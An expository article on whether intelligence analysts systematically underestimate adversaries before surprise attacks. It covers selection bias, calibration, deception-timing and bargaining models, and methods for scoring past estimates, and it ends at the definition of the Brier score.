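# Do experts underestimate adversaries before attacks, and can this be tested?

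## What counts as underestimating a threat

Governments employ intelligence analysts to judge what foreign states and armed groups can do and intend to do. Inquiries after surprise attacks usually find that these analysts thought the attacker too weak, too cautious or too unprepared. Scholars have studied such cases at least since 1962, when Roberta Wohlstetter published her history of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and they still disagree about what the cases prove. Experts may have a lasting tendency to underestimate their adversaries, or the pattern may result from how the cases were chosen, since a surprise attack is by definition one that somebody failed to expect.

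The best-known intelligence failures of recent decades include both underestimates and overestimates. US intelligence agencies missed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thirteen months later they credited Iraq with weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) notes that critics blamed the first error on failing to connect the dots and the second on connecting too many. The agencies also erred in both directions on Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they thought an Iraqi bomb unlikely before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry, this humbling discovery had a major influence on later assessments, which overestimated the programme.

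### What an analyst can misjudge

A capability estimate is a judgement of what an adversary can do, now or by a given date, while an intent estimate is a judgement of what it has decided, or is likely to decide, to do. Satellites and informers can detect signs of factories, missiles and troop trains, but a decision may be known only to a few people, or not yet made. Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War intelligence on nuclear programmes, wrote in Good Authority in 2018 that even a country's leaders may not know whether they want the bomb, or how soon they want it. Observers must therefore infer intent from indicators, and the political scientist Yarhi-Milo points out that their assessment of a threat depends on which indicators they choose.

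Analysts can also misjudge timing, target and method separately. They may be right that a group wants to attack and has the means, but expect the attack next year, abroad, or by truck bomb. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures* reported that US leaders gave little serious thought to aircraft as weapons before September 2001, although intelligence warnings had raised that scenario for years.

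Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that analysts can be right about whether an adversary will attack but wrong about how well it will fight. US agencies correctly predicted that Vladimir Putin would order the attack, but they expected Kyiv to fall within days. Merchant and Lee (2022) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* that the agencies had overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine. Sue Gordon, a former deputy director of national intelligence, suggested that analysts had relied too heavily on counting Russia's weapons, which doesn't show how well an army will use them.

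French and German intelligence services misjudged Russia's intent. They rejected the idea of a full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv until the last moment, according to Hvylya's *Don't Listen, It's Nonsense*, which relays an investigation by the Guardian. A British defence intelligence official thought the French had started by asking of Putin "Why would he?" and the British "Why wouldn't he?" If StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2022), a weaker source, is right that the French and German services also expected Ukraine to lose, then they underestimated Russia's intent and overestimated its capability. The French case may be less clear-cut. General Thierry Burkhard, in remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2022), recalled that his services had stressed how costly a conquest would be. By his account, a fairly accurate view of the war's cost contributed to a wrong forecast of Putin's decision. Whether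 Western experts "underestimated Russia" in 2022 can therefore be answered only for specific experts and specific aspects of Russia.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services usually divide warnings into strategic and tactical, depending on how specific they are. *Strategic Warning* (Davis 2003), a paper for the CIA's school of analysis, explains the distinction. Strategic warning is notice that a danger exists or is growing, given early enough for a government to reconsider its defences. It rests mostly on inference. Tactical warning concerns a particular incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. Davis compares the government to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come, but who can fit better locks if she knows that burglaries in the street are rising.

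By these definitions, famous attacks are often narrower surprises than their fame suggests. A writer in Small Wars Journal classes both Pearl Harbor and 11 September as tactical surprises, despite their large consequences. One kind of warning can also fail when the other succeeds. In September 1962 US analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which was a failure of strategic warning, but the next month they identified the missiles before they became operational. Bollfrass sees the reverse in North Korea. US agencies missed particular nuclear and missile tests, and reportedly told President Trump that he had at least four years before a North Korean missile could reach an American city. Yet decades earlier they had warned that North Korea would gain this ability at about the time it did. A study that scored only the last forecast would record an underestimate,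 even though the long-range warning was about right.

### The estimate and the response

A government can be unprepared even when its analysts are right. In 1990, US intelligence accurately judged that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence. *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure* (Gomez, 2025) recounts that the estimate had no visible effect on policy and that officials seemed surprised when the fighting began. People still call such episodes intelligence failures, and Gomez found no agreed definition of the term in the literature that would exclude them. When a policymaker does not act on an analyst's warning, the analyst has not underestimated the threat. The policymaker may have underestimated it, or may have believed the warning but been unwilling to accept the consequences of acting on it.

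*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses the strategist Thomas Mahnken's chain of four links from an enemy's action to the state's decision. Intelligence services may fail to observe the action. If they do collect the data, analysts may misread them, and even a sound analysis may fail to get a decision-maker to act. Only a misreading is plainly an error of expert judgement. Davis argued that before September 2001 analysts gave strategic warning, and that officials received and believed it but did not take adequate measures. He was writing for a CIA centre, and an account that clears the analysts suits the CIA. Thomas Kean, the chairman of the 9/11 Commission, said "We did not grasp the magnitude" of the threat. This describes a misjudgement, but he attributed it to the government as a whole.

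When the documents stay secret, outsiders often cannot tell whether experts misjudged a threat or their government ignored the warnings. Michaels reports in *Caught off guard* that after the invasion of Ukraine, critics faulted Germany's foreign intelligence service for weak warnings, while its officials replied that nobody had heeded them. Responsibility for exaggerated threats is disputed in the same way. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) records the charge that White House pressure led intelligence leaders to inflate the danger from Iraq, but the WMD Commission looked for such pressure on the analysts' judgements and found no evidence of it. A test of whether experts underestimate threats therefore needs to use what they wrote before the event, rather than what their government did about it.

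### Misses, false alarms and calibration

Suppose that five of a hundred border crises end in an attack. The base rate, meaning how often an event occurs among all the cases in which it could have occurred, is 5 percent. An analyst warns of an attack in twelve of the crises, and four of those twelve end in one. She has one false negative, an event judged unlikely that happened, and eight false positives, or false alarms, which are events judged likely that did not happen. An investigator who starts from the five attacks will find that she missed one in five and could call her complacent, while one who starts from her warnings will find that two in three were wrong and could call her alarmist. A colleague who never warns of an attack would be right in 95 of the crises, compared with her 91.

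Whether an analyst warns of an attack depends on her threshold for warning as well as on how likely she thinks the attack is. Two analysts might both put the chance at 20 percent, but one alerts the government to anything above 10 percent and the other only to dangers above 50 percent. If the attack comes, the inquiry will credit the first with foresight and blame the second, though they held the same opinion of the adversary. Tetlock and Mellers argue that whole agencies lower their threshold after being criticized for a miss, then raise it again when false alarms damage their credibility, until the next miss. Iraq between 1990 and 2002 seems to fit this pattern, but it is only one country. Tetlock and Mellers also draw curves to show how much these swings reduce accuracy, but they admit that the curves are speculative.

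Stated probabilities measure belief more directly. If an analyst is well calibrated, then about 30 in every 100 events to which she gives a 30 percent chance will happen. If 50 happen, her estimates were too low, and if only 10 happen, they were too high. We can learn almost nothing about calibration from one event, because events with a 10 percent chance do happen one time in ten. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. An analyst who gave each of the hundred crises a 5 percent chance of attack would be perfectly calibrated but could not say which five would end in attack.

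Even this check is impossible for much of the historical record, because analysts expressed their estimates in words rather than numbers. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an outcome that "could" occur may have a probability of 20 percent or 80 percent. If an analyst wrote that war "could" occur and it did, a critic can call the statement an underestimate and the analyst can call it a warning.

It also matters what an analyst could have known. The political scientist Richard Betts, in a book reviewed by The American Interest (2007), called the 2002 Iraq estimate wrong but "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". The WMD Commission partly agreed. It thought the basic hypothesis was reasonable, but that the agencies should have come much closer to the truth and been franker about how little they knew. Either way, a single wrong estimate cannot show bias, which is a tendency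 to err in the same direction over many judgements.

### Two rival claims

Threat inflation means judging an adversary's capability, intent or readiness to be greater than it was. The term is common in the study of US foreign policy, where it often covers deliberate exaggeration as well as honest mistakes. *Alarums and Excursions*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the two separately. Threat deflation, which is not an established technical term, means judging any of the three to be lower than it was. Rovner's *The Foreign Policy Essay* (2014) instead uses the term for a government's choice to play down a threat in public, which he recommended for the Islamic State. The Diplomat's *Micah Zenko on the Dangers of the US Threat Industrial Complex* (2019) uses it in a sense closer to misjudgement and gives Germany's relaxed view of Russia as an example.

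People who think experts habitually underestimate adversaries can cite estimates of weapons programmes as well as surprise attacks. In 1976 a panel of outside critics known as Team B reviewed more than a decade of US estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. It concluded that the estimates had "tended consistently to underestimate" the intensity and scope of the Soviet effort because analysts had misread the motives behind it (reprinted in *From the Archive*, 2025). Bollfrass reports that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated the progress of foreign nuclear programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated it. A plausible reason is that states hide their weapons work, so analysts who credit only what they can document will tend to underestimate it. But this ratio covers only the incorrect estimates, and Bollfrass also finds that British and US estimates were correct well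 over 90 percent of the time.

The opposing claim is that security institutions habitually exaggerate threats. Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, argues that overreaction to foreign threats has been common at least since 1945. His later essay for the Cato Institute goes further, claiming that every threat the United States came to accept as significant in recent decades was then inflated. One explanation is incentives. According to RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004), intelligence agencies are under constant pressure never to miss a disaster. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the agency's Cold War work, describes analysts who hedged towards the worst plausible case because they feared an underestimate more than an overestimate. Another explanation comes from psychology. Dominic Johnson and his co-author argue that bad news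 weighs more than good in international politics, and *The Damocles Delusion* finds that a sense of their own state's power makes people see more threat. Direct tests of officials also suggest exaggeration. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found their judgements especially prone to false positives.

Mueller's strongest statement, like histories of surprise attack, leaves out some of the relevant cases. His "every" covers only threats that aroused anxiety, and he grants that some possible threats never did, which is where underestimates would be. The two claims may also be less opposed than they sound, because they often concern different people and different quantities. Politicians can exaggerate the danger that a rival poses to the nation while analysts predict that its next missile will arrive later than it does. The direction of error may also depend on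 how probable the danger is. Rose McDermott, a political scientist interviewed in the Watson Institute's *Will a Global Pandemic Change How We Perceive Threats?* (2020), thinks that people overrate improbable dangers and underrate probable ones. Comparing all past estimates with what happened would show how far either claim holds, but *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* reports that the US intelligence community does not systematically check its estimates in this way.

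## Why surprise attacks alone cannot prove a bias

Histories of surprise attack usually start from a list of attacks. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases where the event happened and leaving out those where it did not. Bollfrass complained in Good Authority that scholars, journalists and politicians judge intelligence agencies by big, unrepresentative failures such as Pearl Harbor. In his view, legislative inquiries and news investigations make this worse because they expose an agency's errors but not its ordinary competence.

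### A test that can come out only one way

An investigator can test whether forecasts lean in one direction by scoring each crisis 1 if it ended in an attack and 0 if it did not, then subtracting the probability the analyst gave beforehand. The average of these differences over all cases is the signed error, and a positive value means that analysts underestimated the threat on average. A forecast of 30 percent gives a difference of +0.7 if the attack came and −0.3 if it did not.

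If an investigator looks only at attacks, the outcome is always 1. No forecast probability can exceed 1, so the outcome minus the forecast can never be negative. Even an alarmist who saw a 95 percent chance of attack in every crisis would score +0.05 and count as a slight underestimator.

A larger example shows how a perfectly calibrated analyst can look bad. The analyst rates 1,000 crises. The third column of the table gives the attacks that follow, and the last column gives a variant in which some attackers change their target.

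| Forecast | Crises | Attacks, analyst calibrated | Attacks, 20 attackers change target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 800 | 40 (5 percent) | 60 (7.5 percent) |
| 30 percent | 150 | 45 (30 percent) | 45 (30 percent) |
| 70 percent | 50 | 35 (70 percent) | 15 (30 percent) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 120 |

A commission that studied only the 120 attacks in the third column would find that the analyst had given them, on average, a 33 percent chance. Forty of them came from crises she had rated at 5 percent, and the commission could present each of these as a case of complacency. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have seen it coming, would make these cases more convincing. Yet the analyst has no bias. In the 880 crises that ended quietly, her forecasts averaged 9 percent, which is 9 points too high. These small errors add up to −80 and the large ones before the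 attacks add up to +80, so they cancel. Forty attacks came from the low-rated crises because there were 800 of them, and 5 percent of 800 is 40.

The attacks alone cannot show that she is unbiased either. A colleague could have made the same forecasts before the 120 attacks and put the chance of attack at zero in the other 880 crises. He would underestimate the danger by 8 percentage points on average, but anyone who studied only the attacks would see identical forecasts from both analysts.

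Financial data raise the same problem. Chadefaux (2017), in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, used government bond yields to estimate how likely contemporaries thought war was before conflicts between 1816 and 2007. He found that investors tended to underestimate the risk and reacted with surprise when fighting began. But a fall in prices at the outbreak does not by itself show that investors had been wrong. If a war would lower a bond's price by ten points and investors put the chance of war at 30 percent, the price should already be three points lower. It will fall another seven when war comes, even if their estimate was right. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, concluded that such swings do not show that markets misprice conflict.

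### When the attacker chooses an unprepared victim

So far the example has assumed that the victim's expectations do not affect whether an attack happens. But an attacker can look at the victim's defences first. Suppose that governments mobilise when the analyst says 70 percent but not when she says 5 percent. Twenty attackers who would have struck a prepared victim notice this and strike an unprepared one instead, as the last column of the table shows.

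Attackers now strike in 7.5 percent of the low-rated crises and 30 percent of the high-rated ones. The analyst's forecasts are therefore 2.5 points too low in the 800 low-rated crises and 40 points too high in the 50 high-rated ones. These errors cancel, so the overall signed error is still zero, with 120 attacks implied by her forecasts and 120 observed.

She underestimates the risk to the countries she rated nearly safe, which matters because they have the fewest troops on guard. Her forecasts implied forty attacks on these countries, but sixty occur, which is now half of all attacks. An investigator who reported only the average would miss this.

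The analyst need not have a psychological bias. She read the evidence correctly, and her forecasts would have come true if the attackers had ignored her government's preparations. Her only mistake was to treat the attack as independent of her forecast. She could learn from her record and raise the low forecasts to 7.5 percent, but few analysts see enough crises to notice the problem. In 80 low-rated crises she would see about six attacks where she expected four, and even if attacks occurred at the rate she expected, chance would produce six or more about one time in five. If she raised her forecasts and her government responded by posting guards in some of these crises, the attackers could move again.

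A psychologist who saw only the forecaster's scores might well misdiagnose her as overconfident. Events she rated unlikely happen too often and events she rated likely happen too seldom, which is the usual sign of overconfidence, but here the attackers produced that pattern.

### Deception saved for large stakes

Attackers can also shape what the analyst sees. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied states that hold some means of surprise, such as a trusted double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden break with standard operating procedure. Using such a resource risks revealing it, so the state must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod proved that in his model the best policy is to hold back until the stakes reach a certain level. He illustrated the trade-off with a game in which a player pays to stay in while waiting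 for a good roll of a die. On average, a player who acts on any roll earns $7, one who waits for a three or better earns $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks and gave a formula for the value V of such a resource:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource survives being used, and persistence, P, is the chance that it survives a year unused. The factor w discounts next year's gains. Solving for V gives pG / [1 − wP + pw(P − S)], and the owner picks the threshold that maximizes V.

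In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. An owner whose resource has only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year should use it at once, however low the stakes. If the resource is certain to last, he should wait for stakes of 4 or more. Axelrod and Iliev argue that in international affairs the most important events matter far more than typical ones, so they also consider stakes that double at each step, from 1 to 32. In that case, the owner of a resource that is certain to last should wait for stakes of 16 or 32.

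In the meantime, the double agent's reports prove true in one minor episode after another, and each accurate report gives the victim more reason to trust him. The model therefore implies that analysts will be accurate when the stakes are small but wrong when they are large. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better observation technology could increase the scope for deception, presumably because a government that trusts its sensors has more to lose when an adversary fools them once.

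An attacker generally wants to look idle, so deception before a war usually makes the target underestimate the threat. But deception can also mislead the target about where an attack will come, as the Allies misled Hitler before the Normandy landings in 1944, and a weak state may use it to look strong.

Axelrod assumed that events outside the model set the stakes. This fits a spy service waiting for a war better than it fits a government deciding whether to start one, because a surprise attack creates its own stakes. The stakes are also hard to measure independently. Axelrod and Iliev found that their model fitted both Stuxnet, a computer worm that stayed hidden for 17 months while it damaged Iranian centrifuges, and a hasty Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which the company noticed promptly. They attributed high stakes to the attackers in both cases. If we infer the stakes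 from the attack itself, almost any timing will fit the model.

One of their predictions is easier to check. An attacker gains nothing by waiting if its stakes are constant, which they suggest may be true of a terrorist group bent on causing harm. If so, a long record of accurate small predictions should mislead analysts more often about hostile states than about terrorist groups.

### Wars between states that judge correctly on average

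Underestimates can accumulate in the record of wars even if nobody plans a surprise. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that the outbreak of war depends on things neither side can observe beforehand. He built on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states fight despite the costs of war. Both sides would do better to agree at the start on the settlement they will eventually reach. According to Fearon, they often fail to do so because each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to bluff about them.

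Gartzke gives the example of two states dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything and pays $20 for the war, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both states therefore do better with any division that gives each more than $30. Now suppose state A does not know what war would cost state B. In Gartzke's version, A demands the most that an average opponent would accept. Opponents whose war costs are above average give in, and the others fight.

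A state can judge its opponents correctly on average and still have underestimated its opponent's resolve in every war it fights, because those underestimates cause the wars. For every sample of wars, Gartzke posits a "shadow sample" of similar crises that ended in peace, in which the state overestimated its opponent. A historian who studied only the wars would find the same error every time and might mistake it for a bias. Gartzke concluded that researchers can test such theories only on all cases, or on a representative sample that includes crises without wars.

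In Gartzke's example, half of the opponents fight, and he proposed this as a standard. By that standard, if states that are willing and able to fight do so more than half the time, some of them must be consistently underestimating their opponents' resolve. If they fight less often, they must be overestimating it. The figure of one half holds only if B's possible costs are evenly spread and A aims at the average opponent without regard to its own losses from war. If B's costs are equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to $50, Gartzke's A demands $75. An A that also weighed its own $20 loss would do best to demand $65, and then only 30 percent of opponents would fight. Researchers therefore cannot infer a bias from the frequency of war without knowing what war would have cost.

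The argument also assumes that governments correct their mistakes. Gartzke compares a state to an archer who adjusts her aim after seeing where her arrows land, but most governments see few wars in a generation, so they have far fewer chances to adjust than an archer does. He also largely sets aside preventive wars, which states start because they fear a rival's growing strength, and admits that he is only asserting that such wars are rare.

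### Warnings that prevent the attack

A self-defeating warning is a correct warning that prompts precautions that prevent the event, so it later looks like a false alarm. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, discusses a paradox described by the historian Avi Shlaim. If analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels it because he has lost the advantage of surprise, their success makes the prediction false and discredits them. Tetlock and Mellers similarly argue that if anyone in an intelligence agency had had usable information about the 11 September attacks, they would not have occurred. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, writes that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government, since analysts can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

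Suppose that 20 of the 35 attackers in the calibrated analyst's high-rated crises give up rather than look for another victim, leaving 100 attacks. Her success makes her look worse on both tests. Over all 1,000 crises, her signed error is now −2 points, so she appears to exaggerate the threat. Among the attacks alone, her average forecast has fallen from 33 to 26 percent, so she appears more complacent than before.

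Fifteen of the 50 high-rated crises will end in an attack whether the other 20 attackers gave up or went elsewhere. The difference shows only in the low-rated crises, which will contain 40 attacks if the warnings prevented the other 20 and 60 if the warnings displaced them.

An agency can abuse this argument by claiming that it deterred every attack that did not happen. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the adversary had decided to attack and changed its mind because of the precautions. That evidence is usually in the adversary's archives.

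### Reasons to expect underestimation

Mirror imaging means assuming that an adversary reasons as we would in his place. An analyst who sees that her own government would never accept the losses from an attack concludes that the adversary won't either. She will underestimate opponents who take more risks or value the possible gains more highly than her government does, and overestimate those who are more cautious. Mirror imaging therefore leads to systematic underestimation only if most of the relevant adversaries are bolder than the analyst's own government. A list of attacks may make this seem true because it leaves out adversaries who didn't attack.

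Fixed preconceptions can also lead analysts to overlook an attack. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), described how people fit new evidence to what they already believe. If analysts believe that an enemy is too weak to attack, they can read troop movements as an exercise. Betts largely blames this error for the failure before the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973, when officials disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted finished intelligence reports that played down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, by contrast, he argues that decision-makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. Preconceptions can also make an enemy seem more threatening, and Jervis thought that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.

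Experts who expect peace rather than war are right nearly every year. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues came to him every year predicting war, and he was "only wrong twice" in denying it.

False alarms may strengthen this habit. Betts reports that Israeli commanders put the chance of attack higher in May 1973 than in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and in October he could no longer persuade his colleagues. His standing suffered regardless of whether the May estimate was mistaken or the Arab states had changed their plans. Betts heard this account privately from another scholar, Michael Handel, and it concerns a single case.

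Betts thought intelligence failures were inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, and he blamed the major ones mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He did not claim that analysts always underestimate threats.

### Reasons to expect exaggeration

Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous thing an adversary could plausibly do. The CIA's history of its Soviet estimates describes analysts who hedged in this way. They treated Soviet intentions as fixed and rarely considered that the American response to an exaggerated threat might increase the threat. But the same history lists both underestimates and overestimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s, so the habit did not push every figure upwards.

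An agency can issue many false alarms without overestimating the chance of attack. If a missed attack does four times as much harm as a false alarm, an agency should warn whenever the chance of attack exceeds 20 percent. The calibrated analyst would then warn in the 200 crises that she rated at 30 or 70 percent. Eighty of them would end in attack, and the other 120 warnings would be false alarms. She would still miss 40 attacks.

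Unequal blame has a similar effect but is harder to defend. If inquiries punish analysts for missed attacks and nobody investigates needless alarms, analysts will warn more often than the potential harm to the country justifies. They may also overstate the probability of an attack, so readers can no longer tell how likely the analysts think it is.

*Why Hawks Win* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2007) argued that the known biases of human judgement mostly favour hawks. People attribute a rival's hostile acts to his character but excuse their own as forced by circumstances. They also discount a concession because a rival offers it. Both tendencies exaggerate hostile intent. But the paper's list of biases also includes excessive optimism about winning, which leads a government to underrate the enemy's strength. So even this theory does not predict that hawks will exaggerate every part of a threat.

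Tetlock and Mellers think that agencies swing between misses and false alarms, so they expect neither error to last. They base this on signal detection theory, which treats an observer's ability to tell danger from safety and her willingness to sound the alarm as separate things. When stable and unstable regimes produce similar evidence, pressure can change which errors an analyst makes but cannot eliminate them. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarises the resulting rule as "don't make the last mistake".

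Training may have the same effect. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that constant warnings against overconfidence will make analysts underconfident. They cite studies that found underconfidence in strategic intelligence forecasts, though these do not show that the training caused it. Underconfident analysts keep their probabilities too close to 50%, so they overestimate the probability of unlikely attacks and underestimate that of likely ones. Calculating attackers would produce the opposite pattern.

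### Observations that would separate the theories

A long list of surprise attacks is compatible with all of these theories. To separate them, a researcher needs forecasts made before the event in crises of every kind, and enough of them to compare forecasts with outcomes at each level of probability. If attacks are as frequent as forecast at every level, selection alone explains the list. If attacks are more frequent than forecast at every level, the experts underestimate their adversaries.

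In the last column of the table, more attacks than forecast come from the low-rated crises and fewer from the high-rated ones. Such a record is hard to interpret because the analyst may be overconfident, or attackers may be avoiding prepared victims. The researcher could check the analyst's forecasts of events that nobody times to surprise her, such as harvests, or attacks on distant countries whose governments never saw her estimates. An overconfident analyst should make the same errors in these forecasts. If she is calibrated on them and errs only about her own country, the attackers' choice of victim is the better explanation.

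Testing Axelrod's theory requires ranking crises by their stakes before anyone knows how they ended. If the theory is right, errors should grow with the stakes. If mirror imaging is the cause, errors should track the difference between the two governments' appetites for risk, and change direction when the adversary is the more cautious one. Testing for fatigue would require finding estimates that fell after a false alarm even though the evidence stayed the same. The Israeli estimates of 1973 cannot be used for this test because the evidence changed between May and October.

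Gartzke's argument can be tested in a way that Fearon suggested. Fearon thought that academics with no better information than leaders could predict wars more accurately only if the leaders had significant cognitive biases. The test must compare the two groups' predictions using only information that was available at the time.

If analysts are blamed more for missed attacks than for false alarms, their published warnings should differ from what they believe. Tetlock and Mellers recommend scoring numerical forecasts by a rule that penalises underprediction and overprediction equally. If analysts' forecasts are unbiased under such a rule but their published warnings run high, fear of blame is a likelier cause than misjudgement of the adversary. Tetlock and Mellers's theory of swings predicts that after a missed attack an agency will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, without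 getting better at telling real threats from false ones. If it catches more attacks without raising more false alarms, it has learned something about its adversaries.

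## How underestimation can be measured from records

Most of the forecasts that such tests require are sentences in old intelligence reports, whose writers did not expect anyone to score them. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (2014) that researchers can score them anyway. One objection is that every intelligence question is unique, but they reply that scoring measures how reliable analysts are, not how often a particular event occurs. If the same question kept recurring, past frequencies would answer it and nobody would need an analyst's judgement.

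### Choosing which judgements to score

Researchers can study every judgement in a file or every crisis in a period. A file might hold every National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies) on one country over twenty years. Friedman and Zeckhauser drew on nearly 400 declassified estimates of this type for one article. If a file is too large to code in full, researchers should sample judgements at random rather than pick the ones historians remember.

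Records contain only what analysts chose to write down. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) scored 14 documents from US intelligence and two private publishers, Stratfor and Jane's. Their writers seldom stated the obvious and preferred to describe what was likely to happen. Of the 187 forecasts that could be scored, 61 percent had a probability between 70 and 90 percent. Such records will therefore contain few statements that a quiet neighbour will stay quiet, although underestimates often take that form.

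Sampling crises avoids this problem. Researchers list crises from a source that takes no account of what analysts predicted, then look up what analysts wrote about each one before it ended. They will find nothing for some crises, and should count these separately rather than record a forecast of zero, since an analyst may have thought a 5 percent chance of attack was too low to write about.

Many sentences contain several forecasts. "The country will probably test a nuclear weapon within five years" concerns what the country's engineers can build, what its leaders want and how soon they will get it. If the leaders decide against a test, the analyst overestimated their intent but may have been right about what the engineers could build. Coders should score capability, intent and timing separately where the report gives a judgement on each, and put judgements that combine them in a separate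 group.

Researchers should also restate every judgement as the probability of the more threatening outcome, and code that outcome as 1. An analyst who puts the chance of peace at 80 percent has put the chance of attack at 20 percent. If the attack comes, her forecast of peace was too high and her forecast of attack was too low, and these errors cancel if researchers mix the two wordings. Studies of general accuracy can skip this step. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) counted "will be elected" and "will not be elected" alike as events, so its averages cannot show a bias towards or away from threat.

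### Hiding the outcome from the coders

Lehner and colleagues divided the coding among three groups. The first copied out each future event in the documents, except those that depended on a condition. The second read the documents and wrote down the probability they thought the author meant for each event. The third judged which events had happened. This group saw only a list of events in the past tense, so they did not know what the documents had predicted.

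Readers who know how events turned out may interpret forecasts that came true as more confident than they were. To check for this hindsight bias, Lehner and colleagues had readers interpret three Stratfor documents at the start of the period the documents covered. If hindsight had influenced how readers interpreted older Stratfor documents, the older documents should have seemed more accurate than the new ones, but they seemed slightly less accurate. Three documents from one publisher are not enough to rule out hindsight bias. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know little about the subject.

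The readers also differed from one another. One gave the forecasts an average probability of 71 percent and another 62 percent. Underestimating threats by nine points would be a serious bias in an analyst, and changing the reader alone can produce a gap that large. All readers should therefore code every document, and researchers should report the results separately for each reader.

Errors in coding the outcomes can be worse. When two raters both gave an answer, they agreed 79 percent of the time. Lehner and colleagues inferred that each rater was right about 88 percent of the time and calculated that these errors hardly affected their results, but most of their forecasts concerned likely events. If instead only 5 percent of events happened and the raters mislabeled 12 percent of all events at random, they would record 16 percent as having happened, and a perfectly calibrated analyst would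 seem to have put the danger at a third of its true level. Raters should make fewer errors with attacks, because it is easier to tell whether a war broke out than whether Iran "backed down", a phrase from one of the Stratfor forecasts.

### Turning words into numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had about a 30 percent chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that it had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the report's author expected readers to take this as a poor chance, while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good.

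Researchers can replace such phrases with numbers from a table fixed before scoring. US estimates have included a scale of seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certain". Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest dividing 0 to 100 percent evenly among the seven terms and using the middle of each band, which gives about 21 percent for "very unlikely" and 65 percent for "likely". Twenty earlier studies found that people take "likely" to mean about 69 percent on average, so the choice of table matters little for that word.

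The choice of table for converting phrases into percentages matters much more for "very unlikely". Suppose analysts called 100 attacks very unlikely and 10 of them took place. If the phrase means 21 percent, the analysts exaggerated the threat by 11 points. The Canadian intelligence unit that Mandel and Barnes studied used it for a chance of 1 in 10, which would make the analysts exactly right. If it means 5 percent, they underestimated the threat by half. Surprise attacks come from this end of the scale, so researchers should show their results under more than one table. If the sign of the error changes with the table, researchers cannot tell from the record whether the analysts underestimated the threat.

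Words such as "could" and "might" don't give a usable probability. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* lists 54 of 253 judgements about foreign nuclear intentions, or 21 percent, as too vague to test. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a third of their 2,315 forecasts, roughly half of them because the probability was vague and half because the outcome was unclear. To check whether excluding the forecasts with vague probabilities mattered, they assigned each one a value of 50 percent and recalculated the overall score. That check would be misleading in a study of threats. If one in twenty attacks that "could" happen does happen, a value of 50 percent overstates the risk by 45 percentage points. Researchers can instead report how often the vague warnings came true.

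Researchers who distrust every table for converting probability words into numbers can instead check whether events called "likely" happened more often than events called "unlikely". This shows whether analysts could tell safer cases from more dangerous ones, but it cannot show that their estimates were too low.

### Signed error and the Brier score

With each forecast f written as a fraction and each outcome o as 1 or 0, the signed error over N judgements is:

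Signed error = (1/N) Σ (o − f)

Suppose an analyst made 100 forecasts, 50 at 10 percent, 30 at 40 percent and 20 at 80 percent. Her probabilities add up to 33 expected events. If 43 happened, she underestimated by an average of ten percentage points, a signed error of +0.10.

The Brier score measures the size of the errors without regard to their direction:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

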